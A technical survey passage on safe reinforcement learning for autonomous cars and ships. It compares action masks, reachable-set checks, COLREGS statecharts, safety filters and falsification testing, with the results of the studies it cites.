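At a junction, the paths of other vehicles cross the ego vehicle's lane. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022), Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff handle this with conflict zones, the areas where the ego vehicle's lane overlaps the lanes another vehicle could take. The program computes the earliest time the other vehicle could reach the zone and treats the zone as occupied from then on.

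Suppose another car is 30 m from the zone at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s². It would normally arrive after 3 seconds, but it could arrive after 1.8 seconds. The ego vehicle must either have left the zone by then or be able to stop before entering it. The check therefore considers two fail-safe manoeuvres: full braking, and full acceleration out of the junction followed by braking.

Within a lane, the check uses an invariably safe braking set, which contains the positions and speeds at which the ego vehicle stays within the speed limit and keeps a safe distance from the predicted position of every relevant vehicle. The policy selects from 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, plus the fail-safe manoeuvre, and normally makes a new selection every 0.4 seconds.

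Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested separate policies at three junctions in Aachen, using about 5,000 scenarios from drone recordings. They also trained policies with only half of the check.

| Check | Reached the goal in tests | Caused a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% to 75% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| Lanes only | 55% to 76% | 1.9% to 4.6% |
| Conflict zones only | 30% to 52% | 2.4% to 4.9% |
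| Both | 25% to 30% | 0% |

The lane check did little harm and even helped at two of the three junctions. The conflict zones caused most of the drop in performance, probably because the check on them ignores right of way. Even a car with priority has to allow for everyone else driving into the junction at full acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth, more complex junction because the policy mostly stopped there when it couldn't take signs and traffic lights into account.

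The record of no collisions also depends on which scenarios and crashes counted. The scenarios contained no pedestrians, cyclists or hidden vehicles. Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios that began in a state that was not invariably safe, and scenarios in which a vehicle appeared close to the car before the first check could cover it. They also didn't count crashes that other vehicles caused.

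### A probability bound instead of a worst case

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, avoided worst-case prediction by giving the behaviour of other road users probabilities. Their car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian are about. The specification is the LTL formula

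not collision U goal

and the threshold is 0.9999. The program computes, for every state and action, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula:

1. Give every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each action, average the best values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The learner may then explore only among actions whose value is above 0.9999. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest value.

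This method needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 m and the vehicles' speeds into steps of 2 m/s. That gave 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To avoid the full calculation, they solved the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian and allowed only actions acceptable for both. If there were none, the ego vehicle braked hard.

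They ran 10,000 simulations with both road users present:

| Policy | Collisions | Average time steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| RL with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| RL among allowed actions | 0% | 28.5 |

The random policy is the most informative because it shows that the restriction prevents collisions even before any learning. Raising the collision penalty couldn't match the restriction. With a penalty five times the reward for arriving, the unrestricted learner stayed where it was.

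Ten thousand runs without a collision are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so they don't confirm the bound of 1 in 10,000. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed it, as in Heck and colleagues' example. A car that waits forever could pass every check without ever satisfying the formula, because at each check it could still go later.

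*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also uses prediction to restrict exploration at junctions. It trains a policy to disturb other traffic as little as possible, measured by how much other vehicles have to brake.

### A highway learner from 2026

More recent work doesn't always use a stronger check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* checks only whether the gaps to four vehicles are safe: those ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the next lane. A table lists the allowed actions for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe gaps. For example, if only the gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane is too short, the car may slow down or change lane but not hold its speed or accelerate.

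The program chooses actions using eleven deep Q-networks, each trained for a different set of actions. If the table blocks the first network's choice, the program uses a network whose set excludes that action, and so on. The comparison included a learner in the style of Mirchevska and colleagues, which tries its actions in descending order of estimated value until one passes.

The simulated traffic was slow for a highway, with the ego vehicle limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h). In the adversarial tests, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way in when the ego vehicle came close.

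| Test | Runs without a collision, older method | Runs without a collision, 2026 method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, normal traffic | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving at an exit, normal traffic | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Joining from a slip road, adversarial | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Leaving at an exit, adversarial | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In normal traffic, the 2026 method also took the exit more often, in 80.2% of runs compared with 42.3% for the older method. But on a road with more than two lanes, the 2026 method collided in 13.4% of the adversarial runs.

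This check considers only current gaps and speeds, not all the places a vehicle could reach, so a sudden cut-in can leave the car with no safe action. When all four gaps are too short, the table still marks holding the current speed as safe, although the method doesn't prove that it is. A set-based check would account for lawful cut-ins, but it might also have failed some of these tests, because legal safety doesn't cover unlawful cut-ins, such as forcing a way into a gap that is too small. The collision rates don't separate crashes by fault.

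### Which law the masks enforced

| Learner | What the check enforced |
| --- | --- |
| Mirchevska and colleagues, 2018 | Safe distance |
| Bouton and colleagues, 2019 | No collision |
| Krasowski and colleagues, motorway, 2020 | No collision, safe distance |
| Krasowski and colleagues, junctions, 2022 | No collision, safe distance, speed limit |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, 2026 | Safe distance |

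None of these learners had to obey rules about right of way, traffic lights or overtaking. In Bouton and colleagues' simulation, the other car always yields to a crossing pedestrian and gives priority when it turns left, but the ego vehicle is not required to do either. They chose LTL because it can express rules from regulators, but their formula contains no traffic rule.

Developers can add other rules to a mask by writing them as symbolic conditions. Sharifi and colleagues, whose filtered learner never collided or left the lanes in training, use first-order logic. Their program turns the traffic scene into facts, such as the position and speed of each vehicle. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions, for example "changing left is unsafe if a vehicle is in the left lane and is too close". The mask removes the actions that the rules mark as unsafe, and the learner explores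 only the rest. Developers can read and edit the rules without changing the learning algorithm. However, an action counts as safe unless a rule marks it as unsafe, so if developers forget a rule, the mask allows the action without warning.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes two masks that come closer to traffic law. Rudolf and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, to forbid overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic. Guo and colleagues enforced speed limits and blocked illegal turns at junctions without traffic lights. The paper's own mask removes steering changes that are too abrupt, which speeds up learning but is unrelated to traffic law.

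*A Framework for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) covers more of the law at a junction. Its LTL rules require a car to stop in the stop region, enter only when the junction is clear and wait until it has priority. LTL preconditions also restrict which manoeuvres are available, so the car can't choose to change lane inside the junction.

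These rules were not strictly guaranteed to hold. A separately trained policy carries out each manoeuvre, and if it breaks a rule, the attempt ends with a penalty. Adding further LTL conditions in training raised the success rate from 46% to 94% for stopping, and from 0% to 94% for waiting and then driving on. Both manoeuvres still failed in 6% of attempts, so they are far from verified.

### Reachable sets that obey traffic rules

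A reachable set contains every position and speed that the ego vehicle could have at a given moment. Lin and colleagues use such sets in SANDRA to check driving actions against several rules at once. They write both the action and the rules in LTL over finite traces, in which "always" means "at every step up to the planning horizon". The check then works as follows:

1. Join the action's formula to the traffic rules with "and".
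2. Compute which states the car could reach in the next time step.
3. Remove the states that overlap with another vehicle's predicted position or break the formula.
4. Repeat until the horizon, and reject the action if the set becomes empty.

Suppose the limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and the proposed action is to accelerate, which SANDRA defines as an acceleration above 0.2 m/s² at every step. A car that starts at 13.0 m/s will exceed 13.6 m/s after 3 seconds, so the set then contains the speeds between 13.6 and 13.9 m/s, and the action passes. A car that starts at 13.5 m/s has no lawful speeds left after 2 seconds, so the program rejects the action.

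The sets are slightly too large because computing them exactly is generally infeasible. An empty set therefore proves that no compliant trajectory exists, but there may be no compliant trajectory even when the set is nonempty. A planner still has to find a trajectory inside the sets, and it needs a fail-safe plan ready in case it can't.

Lin and colleagues enforced three German rules on keeping a safe distance, not braking abruptly without reason, and obeying the speed limit. In one test, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. The language model proposed accelerating into the right lane, then moving right at a steady speed, then slowing down in the current lane. The program rejected the first two because they led to collisions. Slowing down avoided a collision but couldn't satisfy all three rules, because the car couldn't keep a safe distance without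 braking abruptly. The car carried out its fail-safe plan and stopped. In Lin and colleagues' formula, a fail-safe manoeuvre counts as a reason for abrupt braking, which resolves the conflict between the distance and braking rules.

They also tested versions of SANDRA in highway-env, with 30 runs of 30 steps in each of three traffic settings. DiLu, an earlier driver based on a language model, served as the comparison. These are the results for dense traffic on four lanes:

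| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps obeying all three rules | Distance covered | Steps with fail-safe braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 95 m | none |
| Most likely prediction | 73.3% | 10.9 | 94 m | 6.8% |
| Most likely prediction, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68 m | 25.0% |
| Set-based prediction | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7.4% |
| Set-based prediction, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 26.9% |

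Set-based prediction prevented the collisions, and checking the rules improved compliance, but the strictest version still obeyed all three rules in only about 21 of 30 steps. One reason is that most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead. Another is that SANDRA uses set-based prediction only to rule out collisions. It checks the traffic rules against the most likely movements of other vehicles, so compliance isn't guaranteed if those vehicles move differently.

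The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the language models took between 0.67 and 5.56 seconds to propose actions. The check doesn't depend on a language model, so an RL policy could propose the actions instead. At that average, the checks for a million training steps would take about nine hours. A full mask would take longer, because the program would have to check all 12 combinations of actions instead of stopping at the first that passes.

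### Repairing a trajectory

Trajectory repair changes only the part of a manoeuvre that breaks a rule, which avoids rejecting a mostly lawful manoeuvre because of one violation. Lin and colleagues suggest using it to reduce fail-safe braking, although they didn't test it in SANDRA. They cite a method by Lin, Xing, Han and Althoff (2025) that combines reachability analysis with satisfiability modulo theories, a technique for finding values that make a logical formula true.

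Suppose a car plans to drive at a steady 30 m/s, but a limit of 25 m/s begins 100 m ahead. The car needs 69 m to slow down if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², so it can keep the first second of its plan and replace the rest with braking. If it waited longer, it would have to brake harder.

A car can repair a violation of a rule of the form "if A then B" by making B true or by making A false. If it is too close to the vehicle ahead, it can slow down (making B true) or change lane so that the vehicle is no longer ahead of it (making A false). Either repair may stay closer to the policy's proposed action than an emergency stop would. This would reduce the mismatch between proposed and executed actions, which can disturb PPO.

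### The price of caution

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their motorway policy drives more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted regions leave little free space. Its average speed was almost the same as the human drivers', but the recordings contained only one lane change per ten scenarios, so the traffic was seldom demanding. At the Aachen junctions, the full check lowered the car's rate of reaching its goal in test scenarios by 19 to 46 percentage points, depending on the junction.

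The experiments probably overstate how much verification lowers the car's success rate. The recorded vehicles don't react to the car, so none of them slow down to let it in. The recordings are also short, so a car that waits a few seconds for a gap may run out of time and count as having failed, when on a real road it would only arrive later. But none of these studies measured how braking without an obvious reason affects the people behind the car.

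One remedy is to make the predicted regions smaller without excluding any lawful behaviour. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff account for how vehicles affect each other, which they left out of their earlier prediction method. For instance, a car behind a lorry can't occupy the space in front of the lorry without changing lane.

Adding right of way to the prediction could help more at junctions, because the program could leave out the possibility that a driver who has to give way enters the junction. Krasowski and colleagues expect this to make the car less cautious at crowded junctions, and say that preliminary experiments at the junction they had excluded support this. But the car would then depend on other drivers obeying the priority rules, and a driver who ignored a stop sign could cause a crash that the present check would prevent.

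## Verified learning at sea

The road learners' checks mostly kept a car clear of other vehicles, and none of the learners had to carry out a manoeuvre that the law prescribes. Under COLREGS, one ship often also has to turn in a particular direction, and by enough for others to notice, while the second ship holds its course and speed.

Krasowski and Althoff describe their 2024 system as the first safe RL method that provably satisfies formalised collision-avoidance rules on the open sea. It adds three parts to an ordinary PPO learner: a statechart that tracks which rule applies, a search for manoeuvres that comply with that rule, and an emergency controller. Action masking then restricts the policy to the actions these parts allow.

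### Five assumptions

The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

1. The ship is on the open sea, without traffic signs, separation zones or fixed obstacles.
2. There is exactly one other vessel, and both vessels are power-driven.
3. The ego vessel moves exactly as its model predicts.
4. The ego vessel observes the other vessel's position, heading and speed without error.
5. No encounter rule applies at the start.

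The second assumption rules out the conflicting duties that a third ship can cause. The third is a big simplification, because in the model the policy sets the acceleration and turning rate directly and the ship always moves in the direction it points. A real ship takes time to start turning, slides sideways in a turn and drifts with wind and current. The assumption held in the experiments because the simulator used the same model.

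The fifth assumption matters because the formulas detect an encounter only at its start. The crossing rule, for example, applies only if there is no crossing encounter now and there will be one from the next step on. If the system started up in the middle of an encounter, the rule would not apply to that encounter, and the ship would count as compliant whatever it did. Some of the test scenarios may come close to this situation, since they begin well inside the 420-second horizon for an encounter. The statechart would still react, because it tests for a collision course directly.

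### The statechart

A statechart is an automaton whose states can contain other states. This one has an emergency state and a group of five states for normal operation.

| State | When the ship enters it | Actions the policy may take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | No collision course | All 49 combinations of acceleration and turning rate |
| Stand-on | The other ship has to give way | Only "keep course and speed" |
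| Crossing, giving way | The other ship crosses from the right | Right turns that the search has verified |
| Head-on | The other ship approaches from ahead | Right turns that the search has verified |
| Overtaking | The ego vessel is catching up from behind | Verified turns to one side |
| Emergency | The other ship could reach the ego vessel's path in time to hit it | Only the emergency controller's action |

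The ego vessel returns to the free state when the collision course ends. The emergency state takes priority over all the others. Once a give-way manoeuvre has begun, the other two give-way rules don't apply until the collision course ends, so a small shift in the geometry can't change the vessel's duty halfway through a turn. The stand-on rule ranks lowest, so if a course change by the other ship makes the ego vessel the give-way vessel, the statechart moves to the matching give-way state.

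COLREGS does not specify which side to overtake on. The system turns left if the other ship is heading further to the right than the ego vessel, and right otherwise.

An emergency ends when the other ship is behind the ego vessel, is moving away and is more than 350 m (two ego vessel lengths) from it. The printed formula mistakenly reverses the distance test.

The policy can choose freely only when no rule applies. In a give-way state it chooses from a short list of actions, and in the stand-on and emergency states it has only one.

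### Searching for a lawful turn

The list for the give-way states comes from a search that builds manoeuvres out of 40-second segments:

1. Take a turning action in the required direction and hold it for one segment. Drop it if it turns the ship by less than 20° in that time.
2. Simulate both ships, with the other one keeping its course and speed.
3. Accept the manoeuvre if the ships' outlines never overlap on the way and they are not on a collision course at the end. The other ship's outline includes a margin of two ship lengths.
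4. If the manoeuvre fails, extend it by another segment, which either continues the turn or goes straight at the same or a higher speed.
5. Stop at the shortest duration for which some manoeuvre passes, and give up at 200 seconds.

The search stays small because the ship must keep the same acceleration in every segment after it stops turning. With the published settings, the four accelerations of zero or more give 17 possible 200-second manoeuvres for each starting turn. If the ship could choose among all 49 actions in each of the last four segments, there would be about 5.8 million.

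In step 2, the program uses a single predicted path for the other ship instead of every path it might take. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, COLREGS requires the other ship to behave as predicted. In a head-on encounter, the other ship must also turn right, so the prediction is cautious and the ego vessel turns further than it needs to.

### One crossing encounter

In an invented encounter with these settings, the ego vessel is heading north at 5 m/s. Another ship is 54° to its right and 3.6 km away, heading west at 7 m/s. If neither changes course, they collide in 415 seconds. That is inside the 420-second horizon, so the statechart enters the crossing state and the ego vessel has to turn right.

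The ship can turn right at three rates. The slowest turns it only 14° in 40 seconds, so the search drops that rate. The middle rate turns the ship 28° and the fastest 41°.

The program tests for a collision course by comparing the angle between the ships' relative motion and the line to the other ship with the half-angle of the collision cone around that line. The figures below use a radius of 600 m for the enlarged circle and allow for the ego vessel being 1 m/s faster than planned.

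| Manoeuvre | Angle of relative motion | Reach of the cone | Collision course over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle rate for 40 s | 7.6° | 10.8° | no |
| Fastest rate for 40 s | 14.1° | 10.9° | yes |
| Middle rate for 40 s, then straight for 40 s | 9.1° | 12.4° | no |
| Middle rate for 80 s | 22.5° | 12.5° | yes |

Speeding up on the straight segment makes things worse, because the ego vessel is trying to pass behind the other ship.

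The program searches separately for each starting turn. It finds a manoeuvre after one segment for the fastest turn and after two for the middle turn, so both stay available and every other action gets a probability of zero. If the policy had given the middle turn a probability of 3% and the fastest 1%, it now picks them with probabilities of 75% and 25%.

After the fastest turn, the statechart returns to the free state. After 40 seconds of the middle turn, the policy has to keep the ship turning, because that is the only continuation that passed. In the free state, the ship may turn back towards its goal. If that puts the ships on a collision course again, the search starts over.

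### When the search finds nothing

The search can also reach 200 seconds without finding a manoeuvre that passes. It then returns an empty set, and Krasowski and Althoff don't make clear what happens next. They write that if the set is empty, the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel and may only keep its course and speed. Read literally, this would make a give-way vessel hold its course when it has to turn.

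Their proof of compliance assumes that the search finds a verified manoeuvre. Once the ship has started one, the rest of that manoeuvre provides the next action, provided the other ship behaves as predicted. But the induction behind a shield also needs a verified manoeuvre to be available when a new encounter begins, and nothing guarantees this. A guarantee would require proving that the rules' time limits always leave room to comply, which they defer to future work.

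If the ship did hold its course, the emergency controller would eventually take over. In the experiments the verified policy never broke a rule, so either the search always succeeded or an emergency came first. Rather than rely on that, a developer would be safer calling the emergency controller at once, or choosing the manoeuvre that violates the rules least, as a minimum-violation planner does, and logging the event in either case.

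### Emergencies

The emergency check does consider everything the other ship might do, assuming that it speeds up, slows down or swerves at no more than 0.045 m/s² and stays below 10 m/s. Over the 180 seconds of the check, the acceleration limit allows the ship to end up as far as 729 m from where its present course would take it. For two ships crossing at right angles at 6 m/s, the check triggers an emergency roughly four and a half minutes before the predicted collision. A stand-on vessel that detects the encounter 420 seconds before the predicted collision therefore holds its course for about two and a half minutes.

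The acceleration limit of 0.045 m/s² looks low. At 6 m/s, a ship turning at the ego vessel's fastest normal rate would be about 330 m from its straight-line position after 80 seconds, but the prediction allows for only 144 m. Either the model of the ego vessel is too agile or the prediction fails to cover ships that can turn as fast. Krasowski and Althoff say that the limits have to cover what real vessels do.

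The controller has three modes:

- **Ahead.** If the other ship is within 45° of the bow and coming roughly the opposite way, steering for its stern would bring the ships head-on. The ego vessel turns 90° instead. If the emergency isn't over after it has covered three of the other ship's lengths, it switches to the base mode.
- **Stern.** If the other ship is almost directly behind and still far off, the ego vessel speeds up for 60 seconds and then holds its speed. This puts it about 430 m further ahead after three minutes. The controller uses this mode only if the set-based prediction shows that it resolves the emergency.
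- **Base.** In all other cases the ego vessel steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

In the ahead and base modes, the controller can use the ship's full range of acceleration and turning, which is wider than the range the policy can use in normal operation.

Emergencies were common in the experiments because the other ship followed a nearly straight course and never gave way. When the ego vessel had the duty to stand on, it had to hold its course until the check detected an emergency.

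### Built and recorded scenarios

Krasowski and Althoff compared three kinds of policy. The baseline had only a collision penalty, the rule-reward policy also had a reward term for COLREGS, and the verified policy had the same reward and also used the mask. They trained each kind with ten random seeds for three million steps on 70% of their 2,000 constructed scenarios and tested it on the remaining 600. They also tested the first two with the mask switched on only after training.

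| Policy | Mask in the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per episode | Steps in emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | n/a |
| Rule reward | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | n/a |
| Baseline | yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule reward | yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Verified | yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

The verified policy broke no rules and reached the goal about as often as the baseline, though its episodes lasted about 80 seconds longer on average. Each time step in which a vessel breaks its stand-on duty counts as one violation, while a missed give-way manoeuvre counts once for the whole encounter. An average of 2.65 violations could therefore come from a single stand-on vessel that was off course for half a minute.

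Adding the mask only after training roughly halved the rate of reaching the goal at sea, although on the motorway this worked as well as training with the mask. Krasowski and Althoff attribute the drop to the mask leading the policies into states they had rarely or never visited in training. The mask is also far more intrusive at sea, where it can hold a ship on one course for minutes and then turn it onto another, while the motorway mask only removed some of three choices. How often a check will intervene seems a good guide to whether the learner should train with it.

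The second test supports this. Krasowski and Althoff searched a month of position reports from three areas off the US coast and found only 49 critical encounters. In each encounter, they replaced one vessel with the ego vessel.

| Policy | Mask in the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per episode | Steps in emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | no | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 | n/a |
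| Rule reward | no | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | n/a |
| Baseline | yes | 78.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.4% |
| Rule reward | yes | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Verified | yes | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 3.0% |

These encounters were easier and the mask intervened less often. Adding it late lowered the goal-reaching rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and the three masked policies did not differ significantly on that rate. With 49 scenarios and ten seeds, a collision rate of 0.41% is only two of 490 runs.

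### What the proof covers

By the theorem, a policy restricted to these actions follows the formalised rules if the five assumptions hold and the search succeeds. The absence of collisions is only an empirical result. The verified policy had none in 6,000 test runs, which consisted of 600 scenarios run ten times each. If each scenario is counted once, the result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.5% in encounters of this kind.

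The proof can't cover collisions because the last defence against them is the emergency controller, which Krasowski and Althoff couldn't verify without a legal definition of minimising risk. They conclude that the controller avoids collisions in the situations they studied even if the other vessel breaks the rules. But the other vessel broke them only by failing to turn. A ship that gives way late, or turns towards the ego vessel during an emergency, would be a harder test.

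### Waves and uncertain motion

Krasowski later worked on the third assumption, that the ship moves as its model predicts. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) monitored the encounter rules on two model ships, a 1 m tug and a 2.6 m drillship, in a pool with a wave machine. They ran about 100 trials to measure how far the ships' motion departed from the model's predictions. They then added disturbances of that size to a simulator and computed regions that contain at least 95% of the simulated trajectories.

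A robustness value computed over such a region is an interval instead of a single number. If the robustness of "a crossing encounter lasts from second 1 to second 2.5" lies between −1.0 and 2.4, an encounter is possible but not certain. The tug started a fixed turn to the right as soon as the upper end of the interval was positive, meaning an encounter was possible.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the intervals with ordinary STL, which followed only the centre of each region, and with the usual measure at sea, the time to the closest point of approach. In 40 encounters per method, there were five collisions with ordinary STL, one with the usual measure and none with the intervals. A difference of one collision in 40 encounters means little, but the intervals did clearly better than ordinary STL, especially in waves.

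The pool trials hardly tested the fourth assumption, because a motion-capture system supplied accurate positions. They also involved no learning. The regions could replace the exact predictions in a statechart like Krasowski and Althoff's, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic. In two of the 60 wave trials, disturbances fell outside the range assumed in the simulator.

### COLREGS in the reward

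Most reinforcement learning methods for ships don't strictly enforce the traffic rules. Cui and colleagues note that work combining ship control with navigation mostly shapes the reward using COLREGS or velocity obstacles. Krasowski and Althoff built their rule-reward policy to represent this approach, using a penalty term from earlier work. The penalty grows as the other ship gets closer, approaches faster and lies nearer the bow. It doesn't depend on how long the encounter has lasted or how far the ego vessel has turned, so it can't represent a deadline or a minimum turn of 20°.

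In the constructed scenarios, the penalty term reduced violations by about 15% and collisions by 9% compared with the baseline. In the recorded scenarios, violations were slightly more frequent with the penalty. Krasowski and Althoff kept the parameters from the earlier work, and a larger or better-designed penalty might be more effective.

The training traffic may be as much to blame for the violations as the penalty. Müller and colleagues list several learners whose simulated traffic doesn't react to the ego vessel. If the other ship never gives way, a stand-on vessel that obeys the rule and has no emergency controller collides with it, so the learner gets its best return by breaking the rule. This probably explains some of the violations in Krasowski and Althoff's experiment too. Other researchers train the learner among copies of itself or other RL agents. Müller and colleagues used a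 vessel that follows the rules in their "falsification-driven" training, which uses generated counterexamples.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter is a projection method for continuous actions. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) combined one with PPO on a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship. At every step, the filter searches for the smallest change to the policy's action that allows a safe trajectory over the next 25 seconds. The trajectory must stay at least 5 m from hazards and end in a state from which the ship can remain safe.

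In random scenarios with fixed obstacles, moving ships and disturbances, the filtered policy had no collisions, while the unfiltered one collided in 2% to 5% of tests. Vaaler and colleagues then used maps of the Trondheim fjord with recorded ship traffic, where the filtered policy collided in three of 300 runs. On the route that crosses the fjord through other traffic, the filtered policy had no collisions, while the unfiltered one collided in 17% of runs.

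The filter's weak point is its assumption that other ships keep a constant velocity. In one of the three collisions, a ship that was about to pass safely ahead turned towards the ego vessel, too close to avoid. The recorded ships also did not try to avoid the ego vessel. The filter treats its safety distances as soft constraints so that the optimisation always has a solution, but the least bad action it returns may violate those distances.

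They also measured how much the policy depends on the filter, in scenarios with fixed obstacles. With the filter turned off, a policy trained with the filter but no related penalties completed 23% of tests without a collision. Adding a penalty for each correction during training raised this to 94%. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) describes a similar filter that also penalises safety violations.

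These filters contain no traffic rules, and their design is poorly suited to COLREGS. A filter that makes the smallest possible change intervenes only at the last moment, and Vaaler and colleagues observe that their ship comes very close to obstacles before the filter acts. A small, late swerve to the left could satisfy the filter and still break the crossing rule, which requires a clear turn to the right.

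In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) train a policy with PPO for a simulated 2 m boat and pass its actions through a control barrier filter. Before filtering, they add a push to starboard that grows smoothly as a head-on or give-way encounter becomes more pressing. The filter then finds the nearest action that satisfies the collision constraints. These constraints can override the push, and the push doesn't cover the duty to stand on.

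Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption of perfect measurement. For three seconds in each test, the boat's readings of other ships were two seconds old and much noisier than its tracking software assumed. During training, the learner gave less weight to experience from moments when tracking was unreliable. With three to six other ships, policies trained this way succeeded in 91.4% of tests, compared with 79.7% for a version of PPO without the weighting. With ten ships, more than in training, the success rate was 82.0%. They prove that the boat keeps its distance from a single ship, provided a suitable action always exists. In dense traffic, they let the boat violate the constraints with a penalty.

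### Planners without a learned policy

Some planners handle several ships and uncertain measurements without learning. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses a velocity at each moment by solving a small optimisation problem. For each nearby ship, the planner rules out a cone of velocities, which it widens to cover the largest possible errors in the ship's measured position and speed. COLREGS determines which side of the cone the new velocity must lie on. The planner also avoids running aground, a risk that Krasowski and Althoff's first assumption leaves out, by covering shallow water with circles and treating them as fixed obstacles.

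This fits ordinary optimisation because the side of the cone is a linear constraint. But the planner uses only the present moment, so it has no deadline for the turn and no minimum turning angle. The ship also can't reach the chosen velocity instantly because its acceleration is limited, and its velocity may be inside a cone for some time on the way.

The four systems differ most clearly in what happens when no action meets all the requirements.

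| System | Role of COLREGS | Other ships | If no action qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Formal rules restrict the actions | 1 | Not settled for give-way encounters |
| Vaaler and colleagues | None | Several | Relaxes the safety distance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for turning to starboard | 3 to 10 | Relaxes the collision constraints |
| Patil and colleagues | Determines the passing side | Several | Slows down and stops |

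Stopping isn't always lawful or safe for a ship. A stand-on vessel has to keep its speed, and a stopped ship can still get hit. A large ship also takes a long time to stop. At the strongest braking that Krasowski and Althoff allow in normal operation, their container ship would need about two minutes and 375 m to stop from 6 m/s.

In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) do use learning, but not for COLREGS. They evolved neural networks that steer a team of small boats towards swimmers in need of rescue. On the water, each boat picks the heading and speed with the best weighted score across three goals: rescuing swimmers, following COLREGS and staying in its area. They argue that there is no point in making a learner discover rules that are already written down. The weights also let an operator accept a violation when a swimmer is drowning,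 without retraining the networks.

The drop that Krasowski and Althoff measured suggests a risk in adding rules only after training, although a weighted preference disturbs a policy less than a mask does. Gonzalez and colleagues can also apply the rules during training, but this fixes the team's balance between rescue and compliance. Neither option guarantees that a boat follows COLREGS. A separate barrier filter keeps the real boats 13 m apart, on the assumption that every other boat may turn hard towards the ego vessel at full speed.

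## Testing a trained policy against the rules

Developers usually test whether a policy obeys COLREGS by counting how often it violates a set of formulas in simulated encounters. The count depends on how they wrote the formulas, which encounters they simulated and whether the rules applied in them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms like "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, so two developers can test the same policy and reach different verdicts. It also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions at sea, in which COLREGS violations were the largest contributing factor.

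### Searching for a violation

Random testing finds rare violations slowly. Suppose a policy breaks a rule in one of every 10,000 encounters where the rule applies, and the rule applies in 21% of random scenarios. A tester would need about 48,000 scenarios, on average, to see one violation. Falsification instead uses a program to search for violations by repeatedly adjusting the other ship's behaviour to bring the policy closer to breaking the rule, with robustness as the measure of how close it is.

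Müller and colleagues search in five steps:

1. Draw starting positions, speeds and a goal that suit a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter.
2. Propose an acceleration and a turning command for the other ship at each of 80 steps. A step lasts 15 seconds, so a scenario lasts 20 minutes and a proposal consists of 160 numbers.
3. Simulate both ships, with the policy steering the ego vessel.
4. Score the result by the robustness of the rule.
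5. Change the numbers and repeat, until the policy breaks the rule or the program has used up its 320 simulations.

The other ship must obey the traffic rules during the search, because a violation would reveal little about the policy if the other ship could ram the ego vessel. When a crossing or overtaking encounter begins, the program overrides the proposed commands and makes the other ship keep its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, it makes the other ship turn about 20° to starboard, hold that course and then turn back. The search therefore mainly controls how the other ship enters the encounter. The scenarios contain only one other ship, so the ego vessel never has conflicting duties.

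Müller and colleagues tried three search methods. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, draws a batch of proposals from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. Particle swarm optimisation moves each proposal in a group towards the best point it has visited and the best point the group has found. Simulated annealing changes a single proposal at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on. All three only need to run the policy, so they work without knowledge of its neural network.

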